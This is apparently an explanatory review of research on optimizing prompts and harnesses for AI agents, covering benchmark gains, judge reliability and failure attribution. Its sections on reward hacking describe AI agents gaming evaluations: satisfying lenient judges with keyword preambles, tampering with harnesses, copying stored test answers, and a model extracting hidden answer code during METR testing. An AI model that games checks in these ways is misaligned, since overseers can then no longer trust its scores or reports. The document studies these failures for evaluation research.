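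Most of the 25-point gain on LawBench was elicitation. The starting harness had solved 53 of the 100 cases at least once. The optimized harness solved 49 of those again, and solving them more often accounts for 21 of the 25 points. It failed to solve the other 4, which subtracted 0.5 points. It also solved 7 cases that the starting harness had missed 64 times each, which added 4.6 points.

The 4.6 points from those seven cases amount to an average success rate of about 66% on them, so the system really can solve cases it couldn't before, though only a few. USPTO also had seven newly solved cases, but they contributed only 0.19 points, or one or two successes each in 64 attempts, which could easily be luck.

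Pass@64 also depends on how much the 64 attempts differ from each other. In one test, Kim and colleagues made the optimized harness reuse a single memory for all 64 attempts instead of rebuilding it each time. First-attempt success hardly changed, but pass@64 fell on all three datasets, and on LawBench it dropped to 53%, the same as the starting harness. The starting harness draws new examples for each attempt, so some of its pass@64 score may come from using 64 different prompts. Pass@64 is therefore an imperfect measure of what a model can do, and it may make the starting harness look better than it is.

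The large model showed the same pattern when it got its own optimized harness. Its LawBench score rose from 28.0% to 38.7% with one attempt but fell from 60% to 59% with 64 attempts.

### Answers the old harness could not reach

In text classification, the harness can only rearrange a fixed set of examples, but on HotpotQA it also determines which Wikipedia articles the model reads. Kim and colleagues optimized a HotpotQA harness for Qwen3-8B, used the larger Qwen3-32B as a reference, and made 128 attempts at each of 300 questions.

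One question depends on the article about George Litto, who produced the film *Blow Out*. The starting harness repeated the original question as its second search. It missed the article in all 128 attempts, and the model reported that the producer was not mentioned. The optimized harness instead searched for the name found by the first search. It retrieved the article in 125 of 128 attempts, and the model answered correctly in 122. Bad luck is an unlikely explanation for the starting harness's failures, since a system with even a 5% chance of success would fail 128 times in a row only about once in 700 trials.

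The model's weights were the same in both cases, but the system could now answer a question it couldn't answer before. The improvement extended beyond that one question. With GPT-OSS-20B as the target model, the optimized harness solved 89.0% of the HotpotQA questions at least once, compared with 85.3% for the 120B model in the starting harness.

### The hard tasks

The results are less encouraging on tasks labeled as hard in the benchmarks. Besides HotpotQA, Kim and colleagues used AppWorld, in which an agent writes code to operate simulated phone and web applications. On AppWorld, the target model was GPT-OSS-120B at medium reasoning effort, and the stronger reference was the same model at high effort, which lets it reason longer before acting.

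| Hard tasks solved at least once in 128 attempts | Starting harness | Optimized harnesses | Stronger reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 70.7% | 70.7% to 73.2% | 78.0% |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9% to 92.1% | 92.1% |

On hard tasks, no selected harness beat the stronger reference at any number of attempts. However, these percentages come from small samples, apparently 41 hard questions on HotpotQA and 63 hard tasks on AppWorld, so the HotpotQA gap is two or three questions. On AppWorld, the system could do somewhat more than before, solving four to six more hard tasks, though extra reasoning achieved as much.

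To try to close the gap on HotpotQA, Kim and colleagues gave hard questions more weight in the search. First-attempt success on hard test questions rose from 56.9% to 59.3%, almost level with the 32B model's 59.5%, but the share solved at least once stayed at 73.2%. In another experiment, raising the limits from 4 model calls and 2 searches per question to 12 of each didn't improve overall coverage. All 40 candidates from one search also stayed below the 32B model on the hard questions, though they were tested on the same questions, so this is weaker evidence than 40 separate tests would be.

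The selection rule probably explains part of this. Meta-Harness, like the other loops described so far, keeps the candidate with the best average score, and a candidate can raise its average most easily on tasks the system already solves sometimes. In one of the HotpotQA searches, the harness with the highest pass@1 did not have the highest pass@128. Kim and colleagues suggest building a loop that rewards first successes on unsolved tasks, which might find different harnesses.

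### Why more frequent success is still worth having

Most products show the user one answer, so for a company that runs GPT-OSS-20B on legal cases, going from 19% to 44% on the first attempt is a large improvement. The company also gets it without paying for a model six times the size. The larger model would catch up by the eleventh attempt, but that matters only to someone who can make eleven attempts and recognize the right answer among them.

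Code often comes with tests that can check an answer, but a list of criminal charges does not. Without a checker, the usual fallback is to take the most common answer from several attempts. This works only if the right answer comes up often, and elicitation makes it come up more often.

Success rates also multiply over a chain of steps. An agent that gets each of five steps right 80% of the time finishes the whole job 33% of the time. At 95% per step, it finishes 77% of the time. A user would reasonably say the second agent can do something the first can't, even though both can do every step.

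Expansion matters more when one success per task is enough, as when a developer collects correct solutions to train a model on. A first solution to a new task then helps much more than a second solution to one already solved.

### Moving a harness to other tasks and other models

Kim and colleagues also tested the text-classification harness on three datasets that the search had not used: FiNER (labeling numbers in financial reports), GoEmotions (naming the emotion in a comment) and Banking77 (bank customers' requests). Both the optimized harness and the starting one received labeled examples from the new dataset. At 64 attempts, the optimized harness scored lower than the starting one on all three, by 6, 8 and 11 points. It had a small lead on FiNER and GoEmotions at the first attempt but lost it at the second.

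Since the harness is ordinary code, the researchers could read it to look for the cause. The optimized harness chooses among several prompts by counting the labels and measuring their average length. When there are at least 30 short labels, it uses a prompt that permits several answers at once. That suits LawBench, where a case can involve several charges. Banking77 also has many short labels, but each request has exactly one correct label. For "I need a new card and I live in the United States", the model gave both a card-ordering label and the correct label about country support, so the scoring program marked the answer wrong.

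*Harness Compass* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, HarnessCompass, designed to keep out of the harness any rules that fit only the search tasks. The system improves a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 reported problems from open-source Python projects. The agent writes a patch (a change to the project's code), and automated tests check whether it works.

HarnessCompass's optimizer model may not mention a particular task, test or private function in any edit, or write code that looks for words found only in certain tasks. Each rule it writes must include a condition that the agent can check on an unfamiliar task. Before writing anything, the optimizer model must answer the question, "Would this still help a task from a library I have never seen?" New tools and other code must perform an action, such as running a test or installing a missing package. General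 advice goes in the prompt or the memory.

The search used 50 of the 500 problems and left 450 for the held-out test. GPT-5.4 was both the target and the optimizer. Zhang and colleagues compared HarnessCompass with AHE, an earlier method without these restrictions, and added the parts of their system one at a time.

| Version | 50 search tasks | 450 held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting harness | 54.0% | 51.6% |
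| AHE | 63.0% | 54.7% |
| Restrictions only | 62.0% | 58.4% |
| Restrictions and the agent's own feedback | 66.0% | 55.8% |
| Full HarnessCompass | 66.0% | 60.4% |

AHE gained 9 points on the search tasks and about 3 on new tasks. With the restrictions alone, HarnessCompass gained 8 on the search tasks and nearly 7 on new tasks. Adding the target model's reports of what it had found difficult raised the search score further but lowered the score on new tasks. That score recovered in the full version, which develops code edits and written advice separately and then merges the useful ones.

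This is good evidence that such restrictions help, with some reservations. Each search task is worth 2 points and searches vary a lot from run to run, so the order of the last three rows could change in a repeat. Zhang and colleagues also drew the 50 search tasks at random from the whole benchmark, where 231 of the 500 tasks come from one project, Django. The held-out tasks therefore come largely from the same projects as the search tasks, and the test doesn't show what happens with unseen libraries. The restrictions are also only instructions to a model, and they might well not exclude a rule about the number and length of labels, like the one that failed on Banking77, because it mentions no particular task.

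Zhang and colleagues then moved the finished harness to Claude Sonnet 4.6 without further changes. The held-out score rose 3.4 points, from 70.2% to 73.6%, compared with 8.8 points for GPT-5.4. Part of a harness tuned to one company's model can evidently help another company's model.

### Forecasting prompts in a live tournament

Prompts can be more specific to a model than tools are. Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, tested this on bots that estimate the probability of an event from recent news. In an experiment published in June 2025, Metaculus engineer Benjamin Wilson started with the company's standard bot prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, wrote 25 alternatives. A program scored them on 112 yes-or-no questions, and Gemini altered and combined the best five, until the search had tried 100 prompts. Wilson then tested the leading prompts on 230 other questions.

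The events had not happened yet, so Wilson scored the bots against the combined forecast of Metaculus users. If c is the users' probability and p is the bot's,

score = 100 × [c × (log₂ p + 1) + (1 − c) × (log₂(1 − p) + 1)]

A bot that always answers 50% scores 0, and the highest possible score on the test set was 38.8. The formula gives overconfident answers lower scores. When users put an event at 90%, a bot that also answers 90% scores 53 on that question, while one that answers 99% scores 32.

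| Target model | Standard prompt | First optimized prompt | Second optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | −6.4 | 0.4 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.0 | 21.5 | 19.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20.3 | 16.3 | 18.1 |

Only GPT-4.1-nano's improvement was statistically significant, and that model had started out worse than a bot that answers 50% to every question. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of the three with the standard prompt, did worse with both of its optimized prompts. In the 2025 thesis *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Self-Improve*, Kacholia had nine models analyse and revise their own forecasting prompts, also without success.

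Wilson next tried GPT-4.1's optimized prompts on other models. They did better than the standard prompt on two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1-nano and o4-mini, and worse on Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. He tentatively concludes that prompts carry over better within a provider than across providers. The evidence that they carry over poorly across providers is weak. DeepSeek-R1 hadn't improved even with prompts written for it, so its result may have nothing to do with where the prompt came from. That leaves only Claude Sonnet 4, and the HarnessCompass result with Claude suggests the opposite.

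Metaculus also entered the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt in live tournaments, where bots earn points for forecasting real outcomes better than their competitors. In autumn 2025 it averaged 2.76 points per question, while the standard prompt averaged 4.71, according to *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's own experiments. The optimized prompt did worse in the tournament even though it had earlier improved on new questions. The review lists several possible but untested reasons. The users' forecasts may have been out of date, the questions may have been unrepresentative, or a prompt that matches opinion may not be the best at predicting facts.

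The optimized prompt did better the next season, in the spring 2026 tournament. Metaculus ranked 65 of its own bots against each other, and GPT-4.1 with the optimized prompt came seventh, with 6.84 points per question (95% interval 3.10 to 10.57), just ahead of the newer GPT-5.2 at its ordinary setting. GPT-4.1 with the standard prompt is not among the twelve bots in the published table, so it either scored lower or didn't take part. Two seasons with conflicting results are too few to tell whether the prompt helps.

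The same review is more positive about harnesses that people built by hand. In autumn 2025, the five best bots with elaborate harnesses beat plain bots on the same models by 5 to 11 points per question, which *AI Forecasting in 2026* equates to about nine months of progress in the underlying models. Luck probably inflates the figure because these are the top five from a large field, but the advantage is large and the scores come from real events.

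### Patches that pass the tests and patches that people would use

Software offers the best comparison between a benchmark score and usable work, because a project's maintainers can say whether they would accept a patch. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, made this comparison in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). A "PR", or pull request, is a proposed change to a project, and merging it means accepting it into the main code. Four maintainers of three projects in the SWE-bench Verified benchmark reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, nearly all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

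The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged years earlier, and would have accepted only 68% of them. METR divides by that figure to allow for the maintainers' inconsistency, so a model whose patches they accept 34% of the time gets an adjusted score of 50%. With this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 points lower under the maintainers than under the automated tests, and without it, 35 points lower. METR says maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

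Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions. In more serious cases, the patch passed the tests but broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem. Other researchers have found the same weakness in the tests. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025) cites a study of three coding systems in which 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the official fix. Different behaviour isn't always wrong, so this is an upper estimate of the errors.

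Stricter tests reduce the problem, but they can also reject correct patches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used 60 Django patches that passed the ordinary tests but failed a strengthened set, and relabeled eight of them as correct after inspection. In seven of those cases, the stricter test required a detail that the problem report never specified, such as the wording of a message. The original tests can have the same flaw. OpenAI's *Why We No Longer Evaluate SWE-bench Verified* describes a test that requires a function with a particular name, although a valid solution doesn't need one. A better harness gets no credit for valid solutions that such a test rejects. METR's maintainers found wrongly rejected patches for only 1 of the 27 problems they checked.

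The models METR tested date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may write more acceptable code. The models also couldn't respond to a reviewer's comments and try again, as a human developer usually can. METR doesn't claim that the models were incapable of writing patches that maintainers would merge, and it expects better prompting to fix many of the complaints about quality and conventions. If that is right, a coding agent's patches could still improve a lot after its test score has stopped rising. An optimizer that is given only the test results can't find those improvements, because a patch gets the same score whether or not it follows the project's conventions.

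## How can the score rise while the work gets no better?

Automated tests that accept unusable patches become a bigger problem when a loop uses them to choose prompts, because the loop will favour any prompt that produces more such patches. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the system does no better at what the score is supposed to measure. This can happen without the optimizer model intending to cheat, because the model proposes edits and the program keeps whichever ones score well, whatever the reason.

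*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt edit that improved the score by accident. The target model rated code from 1 to 5, and a loop rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to a set of reference ratings. One rewrite replaced the scoring guide with a placeholder. The target model then returned text with no ratings, and the scoring program filled in a 3 wherever a rating was missing. A constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings than the original 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The loop kept the prompt until a person noticed.

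*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a numerical example of how selection alone can raise the score without improving the work. In the example, a model gives one of five answers, and the scorer badly overrates two rare ones.

| Answer | How often the model gives it | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| C | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
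| D | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| E | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

Suppose a program draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. These numbers give the following averages:

| Answers drawn | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Quality more than doubles with a little selection, but with a lot of selection it falls below where it started. A check of 50 typical answers would be expected to include only two of the kind the scorer gets wrong. The harm comes from bad answers that the search can reach and the scorer overrates. Overrating every answer by the same amount would do no harm, because the scorer would still rank them correctly.

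In prompt optimization, the score can rise without the work improving when a prompt satisfies a lenient judge, when it neglects qualities that nobody scores, or when an edit changes the evaluation itself.

### Satisfying a lenient judge

In another of Wahi's loops, an agent looked for contract clauses that broke company policy and explained what was wrong with them. A judge compared each explanation with a human reviewer's. The judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords, and the optimizer model wrote a prompt that made the agent begin every explanation with a preamble full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision in finding bad clauses did not change. Each policy test set had fewer than 20 cases, so the exact size of the jump means little.

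Held-out tasks don't protect against this. They can expose memorized answers, but the same judge will favor the same preamble on new contracts.

Judges can also be lenient about serious faults. One of Wahi's judges gave a program that used up memory until it crashed 4 out of 5 for robustness, while a human expert gave it 1. The same judge also gave 4 to a library that contained working passwords and silently discarded every error, and praised the error handling as defensive.

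### How often judges pass failed work

A false pass is a failed attempt that the judge counts as a success. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) counts false passes on τ-bench, where an agent serves retail and airline customers. A program checks the final state of the database, so the researchers knew which attempts had failed. They then used GEPA to rewrite the judge's scoring guide, with the true outcomes of other attempts as feedback.

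| Judge | False passes (of 52 failures) | Successes recognized (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| General scoring guide | 9 | 2 |
| General guide with four labeled examples | 17 | 3 |
| Guide rewritten with GEPA | 6 | 2 |

In one of the three failures that only the rewritten guide caught, the booking tool returned "payment amount does not add up", but the agent told the customer the booking had succeeded. The most useful new rule required the agent to fulfil the request and get the customer's explicit confirmation.

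With the new guide, the judge over-credited 6 failures instead of 9. That is a reduction of a third, though Quinn and colleagues describe it as "roughly half as often". Those three attempts are the whole difference between the two judges, which was not significant in the researchers' own test (p = 0.248). On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. Both judges ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small and old model, and both missed eight of the ten real successes. Correcting a judge with true outcomes is a sensible idea, but these results are weak evidence for it.

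Wahi had less success with rewriting. His code-quality judge matched the reference rating on 25 of 54 code directories, and four rounds of changes to its scoring guide left the number of matches between 23 and 25. Asking the judge to write its reasons before its rating, instead of after, raised it to 28. Wahi calls this the only reliable gain, but it is a gain of three directories, and 39 of the 54 reference ratings came from another model that his team had tuned to agree with engineers.

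What the judge checks may matter more. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four kinds of fault, a judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs. It flagged the clean versions of those runs just as often, because the faults didn't change the reply and the judge was reading the same text. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs.

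Planted faults in a scripted setting are probably easier to find than natural ones. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested judges on agents that wrongly claimed to have finished a customer's request. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best judge reached 0.64, and giving it the full task specification made no real difference (0.63). The judges tended to treat a long, complicated series of tool calls as a sign of success, even if none of the calls had changed anything.

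Judges do better on some tasks. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), the best judge of agents that operate phones was 90.9% accurate, and the success rates it gave 24 agents had a correlation of 0.97 with those from human reviewers. That is good enough to compare finished agents. The same judge is less reliable in a search for better prompts, because selection favours prompts whose failures it mistakes for successes.

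### Several judges and exact checks

One response to this problem is to add a second judge. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes training a model's weights against a small Qwen judge. The model learned to write very long replies, ask needless questions and repeat earlier turns. After the developers filtered out some of these tricks and added a reward based on length, the model learned new ones. All of the tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, a judge not used in training.

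A company could therefore have a different judge score the final prompt and investigate any large disagreement. The second judge should not be used during optimization, because repeatedly optimizing against a panel of judges can find weaknesses they share. Wahi points out that different judges may all prefer long answers or familiar phrases, so their agreement is weaker evidence of quality than it seems.

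An exact check avoids the judge's biases. A program can test whether a refund is in the database, and the wording of the agent's reply doesn't affect the result. But the check will score correct answers as wrong if its reference answers are wrong. In one of Wahi's datasets, a software bug had labeled a contract as compliant when it lacked the required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the missing clauses, the evaluation marked this as an error, and the optimizer model deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

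An exact check also covers only what someone wrote it to cover. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) re-examined retail customer service attempts that had passed an outcome check, and no longer counted them as successes if the agent had behaved improperly along the way, for instance by taking a forbidden action or inventing a company policy.

| Model | Correct outcome | Correct outcome and proper conduct |
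|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% |
| Mistral | 68% | 16% |
| Kimi-K2 | 61% | 27% |

The second column is approximate because a language model judged the conduct, and 89% of its assessments were correct in a manual check of 150. The gap is still much too large for the judge's errors alone to explain. A loop that chose among these agents by outcome would select Mistral over Kimi-K2, although Kimi-K2 did the job properly more often.

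### Qualities that nobody scores

Wang and Huang (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* that an optimized agent will always put too little effort into qualities the score leaves out. They adapt an economics result from Holmström and Milgrom (1991), who showed that workers shift effort towards the tasks their employer can measure.

Suppose a company wants its support agent to give correct answers and explain them clearly. It values the two equally but scores only correctness. The agent has 100 units of effort to divide between correctness and clarity, where effort could be the amount of text it writes while reasoning. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so each extra unit adds less than the one before.

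Let w be the value the company puts on a quality and r its weight in the score. A number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the score drives the agent's behaviour, as opposed to what the company really wants. The agent then acts as if the qualities had these weights:

scored quality: λ × r + (1 − λ) × w

unscored quality: (1 − λ) × w

With w = 1 for both qualities, r = 1 and λ = 0.5, correctness has a weight of 1 and explanation a weight of 0.5. The agent's best division of effort is the one where an extra unit is worth the same in either place:

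1 / (2√e₁) = 0.5 / (2√e₂)

Here e₁ is the effort spent on correctness and e₂ is the effort spent on explanation. Therefore e₁ is four times e₂, so the agent spends 80 units on correctness and 20 on explanation.

| | Effort (correctness / explanation) | Correctness, the score | Explanation | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best division for the company | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Agent with λ = 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
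| Agent with λ = 0.8 | 96 / 4 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |

Compared with the best division, the agent with λ = 0.5 scores 26% higher but is worth 5% less to the company. With λ = 0.8, it scores 39% higher but is worth 17% less.

The proof compares the optimized agent with the best possible use of its effort, not with the agent before optimization. If the original agent wasted half its effort and put 25 units into each quality, its total value was only 10. Moving to 80 and 20 units makes the explanations slightly worse but raises the total to 13.4. Wang and Huang's result therefore means that an agent optimized on an incomplete score produces less value than it could, though its work may still be better overall than before.

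The result rests on four axioms, which Wang and Huang consider undeniable:

- Work has more than one quality.
- The evaluation covers fewer qualities than the work has.
- The agent's effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are limited.

It also assumes that the agent behaves as if it were maximizing the weighted sum above. This assumption is easier to deny, because a prompt search that tests a few dozen edits may stop far from any optimum. Wang and Huang also acknowledge that the distortion is weaker when one kind of effort improves several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and easier to follow.

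A fifth axiom concerns agents with tools. Each tool adds a quality to evaluate, and so does each pair of tools that interact, since an agent can use both correctly but in the wrong order. If every pair interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 20 tools give 210. An evaluation with one check per tool would cover 18% of the qualities with 10 tools and under 10% with 20. Wang and Huang prove that coverage falls towards zero as tools are added, unless the resources for evaluation grow with the square of the number of tools.

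They also claim that hacking gets worse "without bound" as tools are added, but this doesn't follow from the proof. If all qualities have equal value and λ is 0.5, the loss in the example above falls from 4.9% with 10 tools to 3.4% with 20, because a score that covers few qualities draws little effort away from the rest.

Wang and Huang also conjecture that, above some level of capability, agents start to put effort into making their work harder to evaluate, and that a more capable agent could then be worth less to its owner than a weaker one. Both conjectures assume that an evaluation covers less as the agent becomes more capable, and the proofs are incomplete.

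In the support example, the company can remove the distortion by also scoring explanations, with the same weight as correctness. But this fix works only for qualities the company has thought of and can measure.

### Changing the evaluation itself

An optimizer that can edit code may also change how the harness runs tasks, calculates scores or records results. Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, call such a change harness tampering when it breaks a condition the evaluation relies on, such as the recorded score matching the real one. Their definition doesn't depend on what the model intended or on whether the change helped its score.

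An audit of published runs from five systems, including the self-rewriting Darwin Gödel Machine, found tampering in every system. The share of iterations affected ranged from about a fifth to more than four fifths, depending on the system. These rates are rough because the audit was done by a language model, which misses some cases and raises some false alarms.

When each new agent starts from an earlier one, it inherits changes of this kind. In the two systems with the longest runs, some changes from the first ten iterations were still present dozens of iterations later, and the best final agents had several of them. Checking only the latest edit would miss these older changes, and a later agent's score may depend on one that nobody remembers.

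Wahi saw agents find stored results from earlier evaluations and copy the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract test, while the same setup passed 68.1% without access to those files. The usual defence is to block access to the test data and scoring code, as the VeRO environment does.

A mistake in the test exposed the agents. One case required them to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support. Wahi now plants an impossible case in each test, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This can catch a leak that nobody anticipated, but only if the leak includes the answer to the planted case. Isolating the agent keeps it away from the answers but doesn't make a lenient judge any stricter.

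### Three results for one model

Once an agent has cheated on some tasks, it is hard to know what its score should have been. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that served as the optimizer in some of the experiments above. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the model completes tasks of that length half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

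| How METR treats attempts with cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR's standard method counts cheating attempts as failures. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that this method puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, while the highest figure is nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

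Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving it out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that are most useful for measuring a strong model, which is why the interval is so wide.

METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its competitors. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A loop that rewrites those prompts could therefore raise a score by making cheating more common, if the evaluation failed to detect it.

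## Can a model work out why another model failed?

In the ticket example, the optimizer model read nine failed attempts, found that five shared a cause, and wrote a sentence that fixed it. GEPA and SkillOpt rely on the same ability, since their optimizer models must work out what went wrong before they can propose an edit. Labeling a ticket takes one step, so there is only one place to look for the mistake. But an agent may take fifty steps, and a bad search query near the start may lead to a wrong answer at the end.

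Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step that caused a failure. Researchers test it mostly on multi-agent systems, in which several agents share a task. One might plan, another browse the web and a third write code. Each agent has its own prompt, so blaming the wrong agent can lead to rewriting the wrong prompt.

### What counts as the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, define the cause through a thought experiment. Take a failed run and replace one action with a correct one. Keep all the earlier steps and let the later ones follow from the change. If the run now succeeds, the original action was a decisive error. Let Z be 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one. Let τ be the original run, and τ′ the run after correcting agent i's action at step t. Then (i, t) is a decisive error if

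Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0

If a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the cause.

Suppose a customer who bought a laptop in 2026 asks how long she has to return it. The planning agent tells the search agent to find the 2025 returns policy. The search agent finds it, and the writing agent tells the customer she has 14 days, though the 2026 policy gives her 30. Correcting either the planner's instruction or the writer's reply would have given her the right answer, but the planner's instruction came first, so it is the cause. An optimizer model that blamed the writer might add "double-check all deadlines" to the writer's prompt, and the planner would keep requesting old policies.

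Now suppose a fourth agent checks whether the policy matches the purchase, and it wrongly approves the reply. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, would attribute this failure to the checker. They look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable, and the run could still have recovered until the checker missed the error. Both definitions are reasonable, but the choice between them determines whether the planner's prompt or the checker's needs work.

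### Accuracy on Who&When

Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected 184 logs of failed runs in a dataset called Who&When. Of these, 126 have at most ten steps and come from agent teams that a program assembled. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built system from Microsoft, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts labeled the agent and step responsible for the failure in each log. This took them about 84 hours in total, or 27 minutes per log.

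The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the mistake in three ways: reading the whole log at once, reading it one step at a time, or repeatedly choosing which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for identifying the agent that made the mistake, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time was best for identifying the step where it happened, but its accuracy was only 14.2%. On the short logs, reading the whole log identified the right step less often than random guessing would.

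Some of these errors were easy to remove. In *DoVer* (2025), Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-4o sometimes named a step number beyond the end of the log. They numbered the steps and added the annotators' guidelines to the prompt, which raised step accuracy on the long logs from 6% to 24%. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on the short logs but not on the long ones.

The table shows how accuracy on Who&When has changed.

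| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time (2025) | 35% | 26% | 34% | 7% |
| GPT-5, improved prompt (2025) | 62% | 46% | 59% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5, direct prompt (2026) | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |
| CORRECT with DuoTrace (2026) | 72% | 59% | 72% | 31% |

The Opus 5 figures come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short logs and 25% to 39% of the long ones. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so the ranking is weak evidence of which model is better. For example, Opus 4.8 found the right step in only one more long log than Opus 5 did.

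*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents DuoTrace, which shortens the log before a language model reads it. A small neural network learns from successful runs what ordinary steps look like. It then scores each step of a failed run and keeps the most unusual 20%, along with the steps directly before and after them in the chain of calls. A language model looks for the cause of the failure in the steps that remain. Combined with an attribution method called CORRECT, DuoTrace identified the right agent in 72.3% of the 184 logs and the right step in 50.0%. For CORRECT without the filter, the figures were 62.5% and 41.9%.

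The filter also raised the step accuracy of the other five methods tested by 4 to 14 points, which is good evidence that irrelevant text in long logs makes the faulty step harder to find. But the short logs pull up the overall figure of 50.0%. On the long logs, which are closer to the work of a real agent, CORRECT with DuoTrace missed the labeled step more than two-thirds of the time. FAMAS, a method that reruns the failed task repeatedly and compares the runs, found the labeled step in 41% of the long logs.

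### What the model gets to read

Who&When records what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. In the returns example, such a log might not show whether the planner had received the purchase date. If it hadn't, the fault may be in the code that passes information to the planner rather than in its prompt.

Chen and colleagues built TraceElephant, a benchmark with fuller records. It has 220 failed runs from three systems, including one that fixes software, and stores the prompts, inputs and tool results for every step. When GPT-4o could search the complete record, it identified the agent at fault 66% of the time and the step where it went wrong 30% of the time. With only the agents' outputs, those figures were 54% and 17%. Saving what each agent received, as well as what it produced, can therefore help developers get useful diagnoses.

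Early mistakes were hard to find even with full records. On Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 52% when the mistake fell in the last third, 19% in the middle third and 8% in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that an early error, such as a bad division of the work, often becomes visible only when a later step fails. An optimizer model with this weakness would tend to write rules about the later step and leave the early error uncorrected.

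A loop may not need to diagnose every run correctly, though, because it bases each change on many failures. On the long Who&When logs, all three original methods correctly identified which agent caused the most failures, even though they were often wrong about individual runs. That would be enough to choose which prompt to work on. But to write a good rule, the optimizer model still needs an accurate description of what the agent did wrong.

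### People disagree about causes too

All these scores count a model as wrong whenever it disagrees with the human label, but the labels are uncertain. The Who&When annotators were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. Ma and colleagues reviewed 29 of the long logs and considered 14 of the labels doubtful. GPT-5 matched 53% of the labels they trusted and 7% of those they doubted. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 24%.

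The review found three kinds of problem, and some logs had more than one. In nine logs, the system had made several plans in turn, each with its own mistake. In five, two agents were at fault. In one of these, the coordinating agent told the browsing agent to select a year in a calendar that had no year selector, and the browsing agent clicked on something unrelated instead of reporting the problem. In seven logs, the reviewers found no clear error at the labeled step.

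Ma and colleagues began to doubt the labels after comparing them with the models' answers, so they may have been more suspicious of labels that disagreed with those answers. The gap in accuracy could therefore exaggerate the effect of bad labels. Still, when a browsing agent clicks on the wrong thing after an impossible instruction, responsibility really is shared, and reading the log more carefully won't identify a single culprit.

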